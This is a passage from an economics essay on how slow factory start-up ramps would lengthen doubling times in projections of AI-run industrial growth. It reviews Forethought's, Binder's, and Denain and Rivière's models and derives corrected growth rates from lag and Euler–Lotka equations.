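| 787, first delivery | May 2008 | 49 months | 40 months | 0.8 |
| 787, 112th delivery | End of 2009 | 68 months | About 48 months | 0.7 |
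| F-35, full-rate production | Early 2010s | About 10 years | More than 10 years | About 1 |
| Amazon Leo, half the network in orbit | 30 July 2026 | 72 months | Not yet known; 25% in orbit on the day | Not yet known |

Planned time is counted from the first car for the Model 3, from programme launch for the 787, from the start of development for the F-35 and from the licence for Amazon. The same delay gives a smaller multiple when the planned time is longer. Measured only from first delivery, the 787's multiple at the 112th aircraft falls from 0.7 to 0.35, so the production ramp was much less late than the aircraft itself.

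In months 7 to 12, Tesla built 29% of the Model 3s it would have made at the promised rate. About a quarter of the plants RAND studied did worse than 50% on the same measure, so the Model 3 ramp was poor but not unique.

### A discount for one factory

Suppose a firm announces in January 2027 that it will build a factory with a nameplate capacity of 100,000 robots a year. It promises the first saleable robot in January 2028 and a steady rise to full output by January 2029. On that schedule, it would make 50,000 robots during the ramp and 100,000 in each of the next three years, for a total of 350,000 by the end of 2031.

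The table estimates what a forecaster should expect from a first-of-a-kind plant and from a close copy of one that already works. It applies four corrections in turn, using inputs that are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Correction | First of a kind | Robots by end of 2031 | Copy | Robots by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As promised | 350,000 | As promised | 350,000 |
| Later first robot | 6 months | 300,000 | 3 months | 325,000 |
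| Longer ramp time | 24 months instead of 12 | 250,000 | 15 months instead of 12 | 313,000 |
| Lower steady output | 80% of nameplate | 200,000 | 94% of nameplate | 294,000 |
| Chance that the plant never works | 15% | 170,000 | 5% | 279,000 |

The expected total is 49% of the promised total for the first-of-a-kind plant and 80% for the copy. If the first-of-a-kind plant works at all, it reaches its steady rate in July 2030, 18 months after the promised date. The copy reaches its steady rate in July 2029, six months late.

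The six-month delay to the first robot lies between the Model 3, which started on time, and the 787, whose first delivery slipped by 80% of the planned time. Doubling the ramp time is a multiple of 1, which matches the Model 3's figure for its best week and is lower than its figure for the quarterly average. The 80% estimate is above Epoch's 60% and RAND's 66% for plants with new steps. It is higher than RAND's figure because engineers can usually keep improving an assembly line one station at a time. The 94% estimate is RAND's average for plants with no new steps. The 15% chance of failure is close to the share of hydrogen capacity that disappeared, and the 5% chance for a copy is little better than a guess.

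Small changes in these inputs noticeably change the expected output. With a steady output of 66%, the first-of-a-kind plant would be expected to make 140,000 robots, 40% of the number promised. If the ramp time were not extended, it would make 204,000, or 58%.

The late start and the slow ramp reduce total output by a fixed number of robots, while the shortfall from a lower steady rate or an outright failure grows every year. By the end of 2036 the promised total would be 850,000 robots, and the expected share of that total rises only to 60% for the new plant and 85% for the copy. Over a long period, a single factory's total output depends more on whether it ever reaches nameplate capacity than on when it does.

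RAND's results also varied by about 30 percentage points either side of the mean, and about half of the plants it studied did nearly as well as their owners had assumed. A forecaster who learns that a plant has no untested stations, or that its suppliers have already delivered at the full rate, should move most of the way from the first discount to the second.

The discount can also be too large. By 1981 some firms had begun to build RAND's findings into their own estimates, and Merrow and colleagues warned that applying the same correction to those estimates would count it twice. A stated date that already allows for a slow ramp needs a smaller discount, so the first thing to ask is how much allowance it includes.

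## What projections of AI-run factories assume about start-up

Several researchers have calculated how quickly robots, machines and factories could multiply if AI ran them without human workers. Their estimates of the doubling time range from a few months to a few years. The estimates account for construction time in different ways and mostly leave out the months or years in which a finished factory runs far below its nameplate capacity.

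### Robots that pay for themselves

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The title refers to a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The paper assumes today's physical technology and cheap AI that controls a robot as well as a person controls their own body, and it estimates in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double.

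One way to estimate how quickly factories could double is to compare what they produce in a year with what they are worth. US manufacturers added about 2.6 trillion dollars of value in 2022, using 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, the capital would double in 5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a year or less for robot factories, because running day and night should more than cover the cost of labour, and better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four.

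The other way is to ask how soon a robot earns back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively does $240,000 worth of work, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar don't accept five months as the doubling time, because the robots would also need new factories:

- Today's robot price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, which the maker spreads over many years. If it spreads the cost over ten years, robots that double in one year must cover ten times as much of it.
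- Builders now need one to two years for a factory. To double the robots in five months, they would have to finish one in weeks, at a very high cost if it is possible at all.

Davidson and Hadshar think these problems largely disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to one to two years. They then cut it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's cost. They trust this method less than comparing value and capital.

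In that comparison, construction time is only a possible extra cost. Davidson and Hadshar call it "a small factor" because very ambitious factories can be built in less than a year. They do not mention the time from first output to nameplate capacity, and their figure for value added comes from American plants, most of which had finished ramping up long before.

Their conclusion also varies. The forum summary of *The Industrial Explosion* gives one doubling a year, while the note's appendix ends at "a few years, rather than months or decades". According to the appendix, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Those industries had to ramp up real plants, so their growth provides more evidence about start-up than either calculation.

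### An economy of steel and machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation in his 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He combines US government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds. He then uses a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann to compute the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything.

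An invented economy with two sectors shows how it works. It has 1,000 identical machines that never wear out, and robots run them at no cost. In a year, one machine can either make 4 tonnes of steel or build one new machine, which uses 1 tonne of steel. If 200 machines make steel and 800 build machines, there is enough steel for 800 new machines, and the economy grows at a rate of 0.8 a year. Any other split gives slower growth. With 100 machines making steel, there is only enough steel for 400 new machines. With 300 making steel, only 700 are left to build new ones.

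For any number of sectors, the condition is

output = inputs used up + worn-out capital replaced + g × capital needed for that output

where g is the growth rate. In the example, let the economy make one tonne of steel for every new machine. Each pair needs 1/4 of a machine to make the steel and one machine to build the other, so 1 = g × 1.25 and g = 0.8. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 10 months. Binder solves the same kind of equation for 398 sectors, plus one for robots and one for the data centres that run the AI.

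His answer depends heavily on how many hours the machines work, because a machine that runs twice as long produces twice as much. With free labour and today's operating hours, the growth rate is 0.61 a year. With every plant staffed around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, it is 0.85. Including the cost of robots at $30,000 each and the computing to run them lowers that to 0.79, which is the main result without lags. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, a doubling time of a year and a half. Binder revised the posts in May 2026 with more realistic costs for robots and computing, which moderately lowered the rates.

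### Six months for buildings, three for equipment

Binder also adds a lag. A new building or machine does nothing for a fixed period after the economy has made it, and then works fully. For a building, he sets the lag at half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones sit idle only briefly. A six-month lag therefore represents a building that takes a year to construct. The table shows his annual growth rates with plants running around the clock.

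| Equipment lag | No building lag | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

If buildings take six months and equipment takes three, the economy doubles in 1.1 years instead of 0.9. Even with the longest lags in the table, it doubles in a year and a half, which is Binder's main reason for thinking that construction can't prevent rapid growth. The table also shows the size of the factor that Forethought called small. With a three-month equipment lag, the growth rate falls by a fifth if factories take a year to build and by 28% if they take two.

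Binder uses the 168 days it took to build Tesla's Shanghai factory as his standard for fast construction. He says most factories take one to two years, and he thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut that to three to six months. But the 168 days leave out the plant's ramp, which was unusually fast and still lost about 11 weeks of full output, based on the sales figures in the previous section. The building and the machines are both underused during a ramp, so a forecaster who counted those weeks would have to lengthen both lags.

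Binder's operating hours have a similar problem. They come from a government survey that asks existing plants how much they could produce, and most existing plants are mature. In an economy that doubles every 1.1 years, about half of all plants would be less than 1.1 years old, and many of those would still be running below capacity, as RAND's process plants were at that age.

Binder later replaced the two general lags with separate ones for each sector, based on industry data. He also added a commissioning period for 19 industries, mostly in metals, chemicals, cement, chips, aircraft and power. In his main case, AI removes all time spent on permits and does the physical work as fast as anyone has yet done it, and the economy grows at 0.68 a year. His model comes closer than any of the other projections to including a production ramp, but it still treats a plant as either idle or fully productive.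 The new robot sector has no lag of its own, although the machines and buildings it uses do.

### The first doubling takes longest

The rates so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose the invented economy starts with 800 machines that make steel, mostly for consumer goods, and only 200 that build machines. Steel machines can't switch jobs, and every new machine is used to build more machines. The stock of machines then takes 1.8 years to double, about a year to double again, and 10 months for each doubling after that.

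The United States is in a similar position. Machinery is about 1% of its output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from 5% to 20%. Binder models the change sector by sector while holding people's consumption at today's level. He measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and its supply is slow to expand. Without lags, and with plants running around the clock, energy output doubles in 2.4 years, again in another 1.4 years, and a third time in another 1.1.

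Lags slow growth more during this change than afterwards. The first doubling takes about 4 years with an average lag of half a year, and 5.6 years with a lag of one year. Each extra month of lag postpones the first doubling by about three months, because a machine that arrives late also delays the machines it would have built. Binder acknowledges that early lags may be longer than his estimates while automated construction is still new. He also expects the economy to have begun shifting towards automation before then, which would shorten the change.

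Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, repeated these results in August. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Binder gave a doubling time of "well under two years" with construction lags included, and about four years for the first doubling of electricity output. The essay does not discuss how quickly output climbs after a plant opens.

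### New methods and new process steps

Today's factories were designed for human workers, and Binder also estimated how much faster an automated economy could grow using other existing methods. It could do without offices and canteens, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and use more labour and less equipment. It could also bring average plants closer to the best ones, or return to production methods that American industry used as far back as 1947, when it needed less machinery per unit of output. Binder estimates that the economy would then grow at a rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months.

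These estimates are less certain than the others. Binder took his limits on how far engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says no measurements support them. The changes would also make start-up harder, since plants with new process steps in RAND's study ran much further below design capacity than others. A redesigned machine is a new step, and so in practice is a process that nobody living has run. The first plants to use either would probably ramp slowly, while later copies should ramp faster. Lags also reduce growth more when the economy could otherwise grow faster, as the next section explains.

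### Millions of humanoids by 2030

Denain and Rivière ask the narrower question of how many robots the world could make each year. They assume that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, but that human engineers, managers and workers still run the factories. They leave aside robots that build other robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and would be making about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

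Applying the growth rates of past wartime expansions to that figure gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière then check this against factory construction times. They expect a new plant built with unlimited money to take 6 to 9 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Construction would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed production.

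The supply of reducers also limits how many humanoids can be built. A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in their estimate needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else buys any. Denain and Rivière think that reducer makers could expand output 10 to 30 times if humanoid makers created enough demand. They conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

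Output would have to double every six to eight months to reach 5 to 10 million, faster than Binder's whole economy grows. A small industry can grow this fast because it buys its machines, metal and electricity from a large economy that already makes them. An economy made up mostly of robots and factories would have no outside supplier.

The wartime rates already include slow ramps, because they measure the output of whole industries that had to build and start up new plants. American synthetic rubber production, for example, took four years to grow from almost nothing, even with heavy government funding. The estimate based on factories does not include slow ramps. Denain and Rivière take their construction time partly from Shanghai, where they count only the time until trial production. They use their 60% discount on Agility's stated capacity only to work out how much floor space a given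 output needs.

By the projection's figures, making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. After a year of production, the Texas plant was running at about three fifths of the rate now listed for it. If the 20 plants opened at the end of 2029 and ramped at that speed, they would be making about 6 million robots a year at the end of 2030. That is still within the plausible range, so such a ramp would weaken the projection but not overturn it.

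### What each projection includes

| Part of start-up | Forethought | Binder | Denain and Rivière |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | A possible extra cost, judged small | A delay of half the construction time | 6–9 months in China, over 2 years in most of the West |
| Equipment | Its value, but not its delivery time | A delay, usually 1 to 3 months | Within the construction time, with reducers as a separate limit |
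| Commissioning | Omitted | Within the equipment delay, and separate for 19 industries | Up to trial production |
| Gradual climb in output | Omitted | Omitted | Only through the wartime growth rates |
| Lines that never work | Omitted | Omitted | Only through the wartime growth rates |
| Rework | As common as in US industry today | As common as in US industry today | Only through the wartime growth rates |

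Forethought and Binder use US averages that include some new and failing plants. But today's industry grows slowly, so such plants are a small share of the total and their losses barely affect the averages. In an economy that doubles every year, new and failing plants would be a much larger share.

These omissions matter less if the aim is only to show what is physically possible. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but very little about how likely it is. Binder calls his rate a maximum, though he expects new technology, which he leaves out, to raise it.

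### Tasks that robots cannot do

In the August essay, Binder answers the objection that some jobs will be hard to automate. If humans must still do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 can take it over, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. By then engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks too.

The argument is weaker if the remaining task is starting up new plants, because that work grows with the number of new plants, not with total output. If one plant in 20 is in its first year today, then at Binder's rate of 0.63 almost half would be, and each unit of output would need about nine times as much start-up work. That would shrink the 20-fold margin to about twofold. Freed workers would also have to learn to commission a factory, which takes longer than learning most assembly-line jobs. These objections don't apply if AI can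 do the start-up work itself.

Binder also argues that slow adoption would delay the growth by at most a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That holds for a one-time delay, but a slow ramp repeated with every new generation of factories would lower the growth rate.

### Chips as the slowest part to copy

The main objection in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* concerns advanced computer chips. One reader suggested that it would be hard to double chip production every year with current technology, and that this could be the main bottleneck to doubling everything else. The reader thought chips probably wouldn't prevent fairly fast growth, but wanted someone to analyse the question.

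Binder replied that his posts estimate how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, not how fast today's economy could get there. He said chips are a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that building more chip plants can make up for long lead times. He assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, chips could slow growth considerably, though he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling. He added that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck inside a larger sector might not show up in his data.

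The reader answered that everything depends on whether more money can speed up a very complex industry, and that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling if not the first. Both can be right. Suppose a chip plant takes three years from commitment to good output, and the economy doubles every year. For every working plant, investors must then have seven more on the way. An economy that spends little on chips can afford this, which supports Binder. But when the boom starts, nobody has begun those seven plants, so for three years chip output depends on decisions investors made earlier.

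A later comment asked whether the problem was limited to the most advanced chips. Those need extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Factories could expand production of older kinds of chip more easily. A humanoid's motor controllers could use these, but in Binder's calculation the AI that directs the robot runs on advanced chips in a data centre.

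New chip plants also ramp slowly. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a forum post, argues that plants would still need to run real production wafers even if AI's analysis were perfect, because the thousands of process steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand. Binder partly agrees, and lists the time chip plants need to raise their yield among the delays that AI cannot eliminate.

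## How a slow ramp changes compounding growth

Binder's model includes construction time but not the ramp that follows. A model with a single kind of factory is enough to estimate the ramp's effect, because growth in that model depends only on how much a factory makes and how soon.

### A delay in a growing stock of factories

Suppose robots run every factory and all output goes into building new factories. Let k be the number of new factories that one factory can supply in a year at nameplate capacity. Without delays, K factories grow by k × K a year, so the growth rate g equals k and the doubling time is ln 2 / k years, or 8.3 months for k = 1. Binder's estimate of g for an automated US economy, before any lags, was 0.79.

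Now suppose a factory opens L years after the economy has made the parts for it. The factories that open today depend on the stock as it was L years ago:

growth of the stock today = k × (stock L years ago)

If the stock has been growing steadily at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

g = k × e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a wait reduces growth less when growth is slower. Repeated substitution solves the equation. With k = 1 and L = 0.5, a first guess of g = 1 gives 0.61 on the right-hand side. Substituting 0.61 gives 0.74, then 0.69, then 0.71, and the values settle at 0.70. The doubling time is then 11.8 months, instead of 8.3 months at g = 1.

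Binder uses this equation to explain why lags hurt more at high growth rates, but economists knew it long before. In *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues (2025) credit Michał Kalecki with introducing this kind of delay in 1935. They interpret the solution as the fastest growth rate an economy can reach, after deducting wear from the productivity of its capital.

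L is half the construction time, as in Binder's model, so a lag of half a year represents a plant that takes a year to build. Many plants take longer. Fabbri and colleagues cite company data in which installing a facility took about two years on average, in both booms and slumps. A two-year build would make the lag one year and the doubling time 14.7 months, before counting any ramp.

Such waits matter little in ordinary business. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of capital when money costs 5% a year. In the model economy with k = 1, the same lag cuts the growth rate to 0.43 and makes a factory effectively 2.35 times as expensive, because its materials could have been multiplying elsewhere for two years.

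### Adding the climb to nameplate capacity

To include a ramp, let φ(a) be the share of nameplate capacity at which a plant runs a years after the economy committed the resources for it. The resources that the economy can commit today equal k times the output share of every existing plant, added up over plants of all ages. Under steady growth, the economy committed fewer plants a years ago than today, by a factor of e^(−ga). Dividing by today's commitments gives

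1 = k × ∫ φ(a) e^(−ga) da

where the integral runs over all ages. Output that arrives later counts for less, because the economy it joins has already grown.

This is the standard Euler–Lotka equation, which demographers use to calculate a population's growth rate from the ages at which mothers have children. Epidemiologists use the same integral for infections, as in *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*. Here, factories replace mothers and new plants replace children. The application to factory ramps is new, as are the doubling times calculated from it.

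If a plant produces nothing for L years and then climbs in a straight line to nameplate capacity over R years, the integral works out to

g²R = k × e^(−gL) × (1 − e^(−gR))

The table gives doubling times in months. Each ramp follows a half-year lag.

| Factories each factory can supply in a year (k) | No delay | Lag of half a year | Plus a one-year ramp | Plus a two-year ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
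| 1 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

At k = 1, a one-year ramp lengthens the doubling time by 2.7 months and a two-year ramp by 5 months. Today's production methods are closest to the first row. The third row is far beyond any published estimate and only shows what happens at extreme speeds.

The same method gives a rough correction to Binder's figure. With buildings that take a year to construct and a three-month equipment lag, his economy grows at 0.63 a year. A single lag of 0.36 years reproduces that rate from his 0.79. Adding a one-year linear ramp to every plant then lowers the rate to about 0.51 and lengthens the doubling time from 13 months to 16. This correction is probably somewhat too large, because trucks and power lines work fully once installed, and Binder's equipment lag already includes some commissioning.

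### Weeks of missing output

The effect of a linear ramp is close to that of a lag half as long. At k = 1, replacing the one-year ramp with another half-year of lag gives a doubling time of 14.7 months instead of 14.5. The ramp costs slightly less than the lag because the plant's early output goes to work at once. More exactly, a linear ramp is equivalent to a lag of about

R/2 − gR²/24

For a two-year ramp this is 11 months at k = 1 and 10 months at k = 4.

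Construction time also counts at about half its length, so a year of linear ramp slows growth about as much as a year of construction. Forecasters who debate whether a factory takes six months or two years to build, but assume it runs at full capacity from opening day, may be leaving out a delay as large as the one they are debating.

Few real ramps are straight lines. For other shapes, the equivalent lag is roughly the output lost during the ramp, measured in weeks of full production. This approximation works well when growth is slow compared with the ramp. When growth is faster, the exact timing of the output also matters. Timing matters in epidemics too. According to *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, the link between the growth rate and the number of people each patient infects depends strongly on how the delays between infections are distributed.

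Production figures from earlier sections can therefore substitute for φ. The Model 3 lines built about 216,000 cars in their first seven quarters, using the estimate of 59,000 for the last quarter of 2018. At 5,000 a week they would have built 455,000, so they lost about 48 weeks of full output. The table shows how quickly an economy with k = 1 and a half-year lag would double if all its plants followed a given ramp.

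| Ramp that every plant repeats | Weeks of full output lost | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.8 |
| Tesla in Shanghai | 11 | 13.0 |
| Straight line over one year | 26 | 14.5 |
| Model 3 in Fremont | 48 | 16.7 |
| Straight line over two years | 52 | 16.8 |
| The invented robot factory, as built | 57 | 17.4 |

Every ten weeks of lost output adds about a month to the doubling time. The hypothetical factory planned to lose 26 weeks during its ramp and lost 31 more, so each doubling takes about three months longer than its owners would have calculated. The Tesla rows are useful only for comparing a good ramp with a bad one, because no economy consists only of car lines.

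The length of a ramp can also mislead, because the output lost depends on the ramp's shape. On the 80% learning curve worked out earlier, output rises quickly and then flattens, so the ramp counts as a lag of only about a third of its length. If output instead stays near zero for most of the ramp and then jumps, the lag is much more than half the ramp's length. Two companies could both truthfully report an 18-month ramp when one had lost twice as much output as the other.

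### The same delay at higher speeds

A half-year lag and a one-year ramp make the doubling time 75% longer at k = 1 and more than three times as long at k = 4. They add fewer months to each doubling at k = 4 (4.6, compared with 6.2 at k = 1), but the doubling time without them falls much more.

By contrast, a one-year delay barely affects an economy that grows at 3% a year. The delay multiplies the growth rate by about e^(−0.03), which lowers it from 3% to 2.9%. This may be one reason why ordinary growth forecasts can ignore ramps, and why growth statistics from the past century are little help in estimating how much ramps would slow an economy that doubles every year.

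Past a certain speed, the delay sets the pace. Let D be the total delay expressed as a lag, about one year in this example. The lag equation then implies that

- raising k by 1% raises the growth rate by 1 / (1 + gD) %
- cutting D by 1% raises the growth rate by gD / (1 + gD) %

At k = 1, gD is a little over a half, so raising a factory's productivity by a given percentage speeds up growth nearly twice as much as cutting the delay by the same percentage. The two have equal effects when gD = 1, which with a one-year delay means the economy doubles about every eight months. When growth is faster than that, cutting the delay helps more. Without delays, quadrupling k from 4 to 16 would cut the doubling time to a quarter. With a half-year lag and a one-year ramp, the doubling time falls only from 6.7 months to 3.8.

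Forethought expects industrial growth to be slower than improvements in AI software, partly because there is a longer time lag when robots build robots. Slow ramps would widen that difference.

### One slow generation or all of them

So far, we have assumed that every plant ramps at the same speed, including copies of copies. If only the first plants are slow, the effect on growth depends on how long the extra delay lasts.

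With k = 1 and a half-year lag, ten doublings, or growth of about a thousandfold, take 14 years if every generation's ramp lasts two years, compared with 12.1 years if each lasts one. The gap, about 22.5 months, widens with each further doubling. When the economy with one-year ramps has grown a thousandfold, the one with two-year ramps is only 39% as large.

If only the initial plants need two years, and their successors need one, the calculation is different. A two-year linear climb is the same as putting half the capacity through a one-year climb and the other half through an identical climb that starts a year later. At a growth rate of 0.57, factories that arrive a year late are worth e^(−0.57) = 56% as much to the economy. So the initial plants contribute

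(1 + 0.56) / 2 = 78%

of what they would have contributed to later growth. The economy is 22% smaller than planned on every later date, which means it reaches any given size about five months late. The delay stays at five months however long growth continues.

The extra year on the first ramp would delay later output by at most a year, because even starting the normal ramp a full year late would delay all later output by exactly a year. A first ramp of three years instead of one would delay later output by about ten months.

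The recurring delay is only a little more than four times as large as the one-off delay, although the economy doubles ten times. Factories keep building new plants after their first copy, so the economy goes through fewer generations than doublings. The average new plant comes from plants whose resources the economy committed 2.7 years earlier, which means 12.1 years contain only about four and a half generations. Counting one ramp per doubling would roughly double the estimated recurring delay.

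Most real cases probably fall in between. If the extra year halves with each generation, to six months, then three, and so on, the delays add up to between ten and eleven months, and growth eventually returns to the rate it would have had anyway. The fast ramps at Tesla's Shanghai plant and the nickel plant on Obi Island support this view, since both copied a plant whose problems had already been solved. But in both cases, engineers who had run the original also set up the copy. With so many plants starting up at once, there might be too few experienced staff, unless AI systems can copy that experience as easily as they copy files.

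Other one-off delays behave in the same way. For example, the shift towards machinery and construction holds back the first doubling in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*. This makes every later doubling happen later, but does not slow the later doublings. Such delays therefore matter for forecasting when the economy will be ten times its present size, but not for forecasting its eventual growth rate.

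### Plants that never reach nameplate

A plant that settles at 80% of nameplate capacity makes 80% as many new factories, and one that never works makes none. Both lower k. If a share s of nameplate is the normal steady output and a share p of plants fail completely, then

effective k = k × s × (1 − p)

The earlier discounts for a single factory reduce a k of 1 to 0.68 for a first-of-a-kind plant and 0.89 for a close copy. The table also applies the later starts and longer ramps from those discounts.

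| Assumption for every generation | Effective k | Lag | Ramp | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As promised | 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 14.5 months | 12.1 years |
| Close copies | 0.89 | 9 months | 15 months | 17.6 months | 14.7 years |
| Always first of a kind | 0.68 | 12 months | 24 months | 24.0 months | 20.0 years |

These figures come from putting judgements through an equation, so they are only as reliable as the judgements. Even so, the difference between the rows is large compared with the error from any single input. An economy that only copied plants that already work would grow at more than four fifths of the promised rate, compared with about three fifths if every plant were a new design with the problems of a first plant.

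Delays and lost output each account for about half of the slowdown for the first-of-a-kind plant. A late start matters less to a single factory with every year of output, but the loss does not fade in a growing economy, because each generation of factories starts from the output of one that was itself late.

### Wear, queues and new designs

The equation assumes that factories last forever. Fabbri and colleagues describe a model in which machines work fully for T years and then stop. With immediate output, growth follows

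g = k × (1 − e^(−gT))

and is possible only if k × T is greater than 1, meaning that each machine makes more than its own replacement before it wears out. At k = 1, a life of three years lengthens the doubling time only from 8.3 months to 8.8, since by the time a machine stops, it is a small part of a much larger stock.

A slow ramp removes much of that protection. With a half-year lag and a one-year ramp, a plant that lasts three years from its first output spends a third of its life below nameplate capacity, and the doubling time rises from 14.5 months to about 19. Binder's idea of building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner is worth less if it takes a year to reach full output. The calculation probably overstates the problem, because a new machine on an established line can often reach full speed much sooner than a new plant.

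The equation also assumes that a plant's delay doesn't depend on how many others are being built. In practice many plants would order from the same few suppliers, such as the makers of reducers for humanoid robots, and a longer queue means a longer wait even if the supplier works just as fast. Binder leaves order backlogs out of his lags because they reflect the length of the queue, not the time needed to build anything. This is reasonable in the long run, when suppliers have expanded along with their customers, but less so in the first years of a boom, when the lag would probably rise with the growth rate. Queues would then cause a one-off delay, unless suppliers' own plants always ramped more slowly than everyone else's.

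Early growth would also be uneven. The equation gives the growth rate an economy reaches once its mix of old and new plants has settled. If a boom began with a burst of orders, a burst of new capacity would follow some time later, and then perhaps a lull. Fabbri and colleagues point out that irregular past investment makes the capital stock irregular later, both when plants take time to build and when they wear out at a fixed age.

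Some output would also be consumed instead of going into new factories. If people consumed half of it, k would fall by half. With k = 0.5 and a half-year lag, the economy would double in 20.4 months. Adding a one-year ramp would raise this to 23.6 months, a smaller percentage increase than at k = 1. A forecaster who already assumes high consumption should therefore discount growth less for a slow ramp.

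New designs are the hardest omission to judge because they can raise k but also lengthen ramps. If a redesign lengthens every ramp from one year to two, it must raise k by 28% to keep the same growth rate when k = 1, and by 55% when k = 4. If the improvement is smaller than that, the economy would grow faster by copying the old plant. A larger improvement would speed up growth, and if each later generation improved by as much again, growth would keep accelerating despite the ramps.

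Terwiesch and Xu's argument for freezing a process during a ramp extends to a growing economy, where a factory that loses time to a change also delays the plants it would have supplied. The best way to limit the damage is probably to try a redesign in a few plants while the rest keep copying the old design. The slow ramp then holds back only a small part of the economy, and later copies of the new design can start from what the first few plants learned.

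## Which ramp delays AI could shorten

The growth equation takes the construction lag and the ramp time as given, but AIs running an economy would try to shorten both. How much they could shorten each delay depends on its cause. Abundant AI labour here means software that can do the thinking of a good engineer or planner, in as many copies as a firm wants, and later also robots that can do a skilled worker's manual jobs. Such labour could remove most of the delays that consist mainly of thinking. Other delays consist of waiting for a furnace lining to dry or for a supplier to finish its own factory.

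The last column of the table is a judgement of how much of each delay AI could remove once it does the work well.

| Cause of delay | What abundant AI labour could do | What it could not do | Likely saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults and bottlenecks | Watch every station, simulate the line, test many explanations at once | Find faults that appear only after thousands of units | Large |
| Design errors | Check every drawing and tolerance, redesign a part in days | Skip durability tests or the making of new tools | Moderate |
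| Planning and supplier coordination | Track every order, warn of shortages months ahead | Speed up a supplier's line that AI does not run | Moderate |
| Skilled labour | Coach workers as they work, copy one robot's skill to all the others | Do manual work before capable robots exist | Small at first, large later |
| Equipment lead times | Design simpler machines, run the machine maker's plant day and night | Remove the time that casting, cutting and assembly take | Moderate |
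| Physical process times | Choose faster processes, overlap steps | Make concrete or coatings harden at any speed it likes | Small |
| Certification | Write the documents, answer questions the same day | Decide for the regulator, shorten endurance tests | Depends on governments |
| Missing inputs | Find substitutes, redesign the product to use less | Supply battery cells or power from plants that nobody has built | Small |

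### Many engineers working at once

In the invented robot factory, engineers spent 24 weeks speeding up four slow steps one at a time, because they could find each one only after fixing the one before. If a simulation had predicted all four, four teams could have worked at the same time and finished in six weeks. If it had predicted only three and the fourth had turned up later, they would have needed 12. Few firms could keep four specialist teams on call for problems that may never come, but software doing the same work would cost very little while idle.

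Experiments would speed up less. Suppose a plant must run eight in a row, each depending on the last result. Each takes three weeks of planning and analysis and three weeks in the machines, for a total of 48 weeks. Unlimited engineers could bring the planning and analysis close to zero, leaving about 24 weeks. If simulation also made three of the eight experiments unnecessary, about 15 weeks would remain. To go faster, the plant would have to run several possible next experiments at once and throw most of the results away, which takes machine time away from making products to sell.

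AI could also help engineers learn more from each experiment. The number of lots they need rises with the square of the unexplained variation. If a model halved this variation by tracing it to particular machines or materials, engineers would need about 44 lots instead of the 174 in the earlier chip-plant example.

The largest potential time saving comes from copying lessons between plants. Suppose ten identical plants start up together and their shared design contains 60 faults, each of which takes one plant a week to find and fix. One plant working alone would need 60 weeks, while ten that divided up the faults and shared every fix the same day would need six, plus the time to install each other's fixes. Real faults don't divide so neatly, since some appear only after engineers have fixed others. But Levitt and colleagues' findings suggest that much of what a plant learns is in its records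 and procedures, which AI could copy easily. Competition is a harder obstacle, because a firm has little reason to share its fixes with rivals.

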